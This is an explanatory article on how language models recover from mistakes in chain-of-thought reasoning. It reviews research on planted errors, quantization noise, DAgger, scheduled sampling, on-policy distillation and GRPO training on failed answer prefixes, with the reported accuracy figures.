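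A model's hidden states can contain information about an error that the model is unable to use to correct it. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained a detector to predict errors from these states. Accuracy fell by 3% when the model had to revise the answers the detector flagged, and rose by just 1% when it was asked to revise only the answers that were wrong.

Where the doubt appears also matters. Jeon and colleagues cut failed answers short and inserted an instruction to try another method, the word "Wait", or an irrelevant word such as "turtle" into the model's own text. None of these reliably changed the outcome. The instruction to try another method worked much better as a new message from the user, perhaps because the model tends to continue its own text but obey a user's message.

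They then trained a tiny network to choose where to cut an answer, and a second one to guess which answers were wrong. After each cut, the program added a user message asking the model to solve the problem concisely. Average accuracy across four models and six maths tests rose from 37.1% to 55.3%. Part of this gain may come from answers that would otherwise have hit the length limit. Qwen3-4B scored only 32.6% on AIME'24 before the intervention, far below its 61.1% at full precision in the cache experiments, which suggests the limit was tight.

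Adding "Wait" sometimes helps a model recover. When Von Recum and colleagues added it after their planted changes in the logic problems, the pass rate usually rose by a few points, and it rose by 20.5 points after an early switch to an unrelated topic. The models also expressed doubt on their own, most often right after a change, and the doubt returned to its normal level within about five sentences. Paraphrasing the reasoning removed much of this doubt, shortened the answers and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. Suppressing hesitation words helped some heavily quantized models, so models evidently can hesitate too much as well as too little.

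### Is constant noise the same problem?

Recovery from a planted error contradicts the assumption that an answer stays wrong once it has gone wrong. It is much weaker evidence that a model can tolerate small errors at every step, such as those from pruning or quantization.

When an error is planted, the model that repairs it is undamaged, but in a compressed model, the noise that causes mistakes also affects the steps that should detect and correct them. This could matter a lot, because in a test by Von Recum and colleagues, success depended mostly on the model doing the repair. They planted an error 30% of the way through a solution and let a different model continue. QwQ-32B solved 97.1% of the problems when it took over from the 1.5B model. The 1.5B model solved 67.1% when it took over from QwQ, about as many as when it continued its own text.

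In the two-state model of recovery, a planted-error test measures only r, the chance of getting back on track, but noise can also raise e, the chance of going off track. If noise doubled e from 0.01 to 0.02 and halved r from 0.1 to 0.05, the model would be on track 71% of the time in the long run instead of 91%.

Noise can also do damage that doesn't appear in the text, such as a slightly wrong entry in the KV cache, which the model can't reread and reject as it could a false statement. The test with five wrong steps comes closest to constant noise, but the model in it was undamaged and had a paragraph to recover after each wrong step.

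### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, gives a learner the practice at continuing after mistakes that correct examples rarely offer. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced it for tasks such as steering a car in a racing game:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the expert's actions.
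2. The learner performs the task itself, and the program records every state it reaches. In early rounds the expert may take some of the actions, so that a poor learner doesn't waste time in irrelevant states.
3. The expert says what it would have done in each recorded state.
4. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains the learner again.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the program keeps the version that performs best in a separate test.

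If the car drifts towards the edge of the road, the expert steers back. A learner that only watched good driving might never see this situation.

DAgger replaces the quadratic worst case of plain imitation with

extra loss ≤ uHε

plus a small constant. H is the number of steps and ε is the error rate on the states the learner itself reaches. The new quantity u is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof follows from adding up the steps, since at each one the learner errs with probability ε and loses at most u.

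With H = 1,000, ε = 0.0001 and u = 5, this part of the loss is at most 0.5 steps, compared with about 48 for plain imitation in the worst case. This comparison assumes the learner can reach the same error rate on its own states as on the expert's, though a low error rate may be harder to reach on its own states.

DAgger doesn't help if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task even for the expert, because u may then be as large as H, which makes the bound quadratic again. It also needs an expert who can answer questions about any state the learner gets into, and human experts can't do this for millions of half-finished texts.

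### The dog purrs

Scheduled sampling avoids the need for an expert. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) proposed starting with ordinary teacher forcing and gradually replacing the reference tokens in the input with the model's own. By the end of training, the model mostly reads its own output. The method improved results on several tasks and was part of the winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning contest.

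The weakness of scheduled sampling is that it changes the input without changing the target. In an example from *Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment* (2017), the reference sentence is "The cat purrs". If the model writes "dog" instead of "cat", scheduled sampling still trains it to write "purrs" next. DAgger would instead train it on an expert's continuation of "The dog".

*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) shows that scheduled sampling is not consistent, meaning that it can fail to recover the true distribution even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Suppose half of all texts are "A A" and half are "B B", so the second letter always matches the first. If the program replaces the first letter with the model's own random choice, that letter is unrelated to the target, which is still the second letter of the original text. When this happens half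 the time, the best prediction after an A gives another A a 75% probability instead of 100%. When it happens every time, the probability falls to 50%, and the model learns to ignore the first letter.

Mixing in only a few of the model's own tokens causes a smaller distortion than this extreme case does. But the extreme case shows that a model needs to learn what should follow its mistakes, not only see them in training.

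### A teacher that reads the student's text

On-policy distillation supplies those missing targets by using a stronger language model as the expert. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at every position of that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The two approaches minimize different sums:

Teacher forcing: Σ KL(teacher ‖ student), along reference text

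On-policy distillation: Σ KL(student ‖ teacher), along the student's own text

The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence also matters. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the student gives the wrong one a probability of 50% while the teacher gives it 1%. KL(teacher‖student) is about 0.6 nats and KL(student‖teacher) is about 1.6, so the second penalises the student more for giving substantial probability to a token that is unlikely under the teacher.

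Chen and colleagues applied this method to four small models with weights averaging 2.79 or 1.88 bits. During training, the student generated its answers with the same rounded weights it would use afterwards, so the rounding affected its text. This is therefore the closest available test of training against constant noise. The table shows results on MATH-500 for Qwen3-0.6B at 2.79 bits. The first two rows use 200 problems.

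| | Full precision | Rounded, after teacher forcing | After on-policy distillation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers ending in repetition | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Answers reaching the length limit | 27% | 95% | 53% |
| Accuracy | 27.2% | 10.4% | 24.2% |

On average across the models and bit widths, the quantized models went from retaining 35% of full-precision performance to 70% on MATH-500, and from 66% to 91% on HumanEval. Their weights had no more bits than before, so much of the lost performance was recoverable.

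The 0.6B model learned from a larger 1.7B teacher as well as from rewards for correct answers, and it scored slightly higher on GSM8K than its full-precision version. The other models learned from their own full-precision versions. Qwen3-4B at 2.79 bits still improved from 39.8% to 54.4% on MATH-500, compared with 68.8% at full precision, while Falcon3-1B gained only about three points.

Rounded weights are also a favourable case because they distort the computation in the same way each time the model runs, so the model can learn to compensate during training. It can't learn to compensate for the particular rounding differences that depend on how many other requests a server is processing.

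As in DAgger, the expert must be able to recover from the student's errors, but a teacher can be unreliable on text the student wrote. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore first trained the teacher to finish the student's partial answers, rewarding it for correct final answers. Students of this teacher did better in maths, on average, than students of an ordinary one.

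Training on the student's own text may not always be necessary. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that carefully tuned training on teachers' text could match on-policy distillation when combining several teachers' skills in one student. A student that starts out close to its teachers may rarely stray far from their text, so it would need less training to recover.

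### Rewards for the whole answer

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own text, but it needs only a checker for the final answer. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. Each answer with reward r receives the score

A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of answers with positive scores more likely and those of answers with negative scores less likely. If one answer in four is right, it scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

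An answer that contains a mistake and then corrects it gets the full reward, so this training can teach recovery. But the reward doesn't identify which step was wrong. The model also learns nothing when every answer in the group is right, because all the scores are then zero. A good model rarely fails on easy problems, so it gets little practice at recovering on them.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, created that practice deliberately. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answer each of 7,500 maths problems 128 times and picked the 2,147 problems it got right 121 to 127 times. For each, they cut one of the rare wrong answers at the point from which the model reached the right answer about half the time. They then used a version of GRPO to train the model on continuing these partial wrong answers.

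The second column of the table gives average accuracy on five ordinary maths tests. The other columns show how accuracy on 131 MATH-500 problems changed when the model had to continue from the first 30% of one of its own wrong or right answers.

| Training | Five tests | After a wrong beginning | After a right beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | −12.0 points | +20.0 points |
| Same problems, no beginnings | 40.7% | −13.1 points | +16.5 points |
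| New problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% | −16.9 points | +19.1 points |
| Failed beginnings | 44.5% | −6.5 points | +12.1 points |

Training on failed beginnings roughly halved the harm from a bad start without lowering accuracy on ordinary problems. But it made the model worse at using a good start, lowering its score from 70.3% to 65.5% when the beginning was right. The model seems to have become more likely to abandon what it had written, whether or not it was right.

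The scores on ordinary problems may have improved for reasons other than better recovery. Training on new problems of medium difficulty raised accuracy almost as much, but made the model more vulnerable to wrong beginnings. Both sets of problems gave the model a mixture of successes and failures to learn from, which may explain most of the improvement. A second round with fresh failures raised the average only from 44.5% to 45.0%.

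An earlier and much smaller experiment used planted errors instead of the model's own. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on 500 problems, some of which came with a flawed first step. One gives the angle of a regular polygon as 180n/(n − 2) degrees, with the fraction upside down. They tested each version of the model on 100 problems, with and without a flawed first step.

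| Training | Ordinary problems | Problems with a flawed first step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| No flawed steps | 41% | 19% |
| Calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
| Reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
| Both kinds of error | 41% | 24% |

Training on both kinds of error did not lower scores on ordinary problems, whereas training on only one kind lowered them by three or four points. But with 100 problems, the difference between 24% and 19% has a standard error of nearly six points if we treat the two results as independent, so it could easily be chance. Amjith and colleagues also suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning makes a model more vulnerable to flawed steps, but their evidence is a difference of one problem, which could just as easily be chance. Even the best version scored 17 points lower after a flawed first step than without one.
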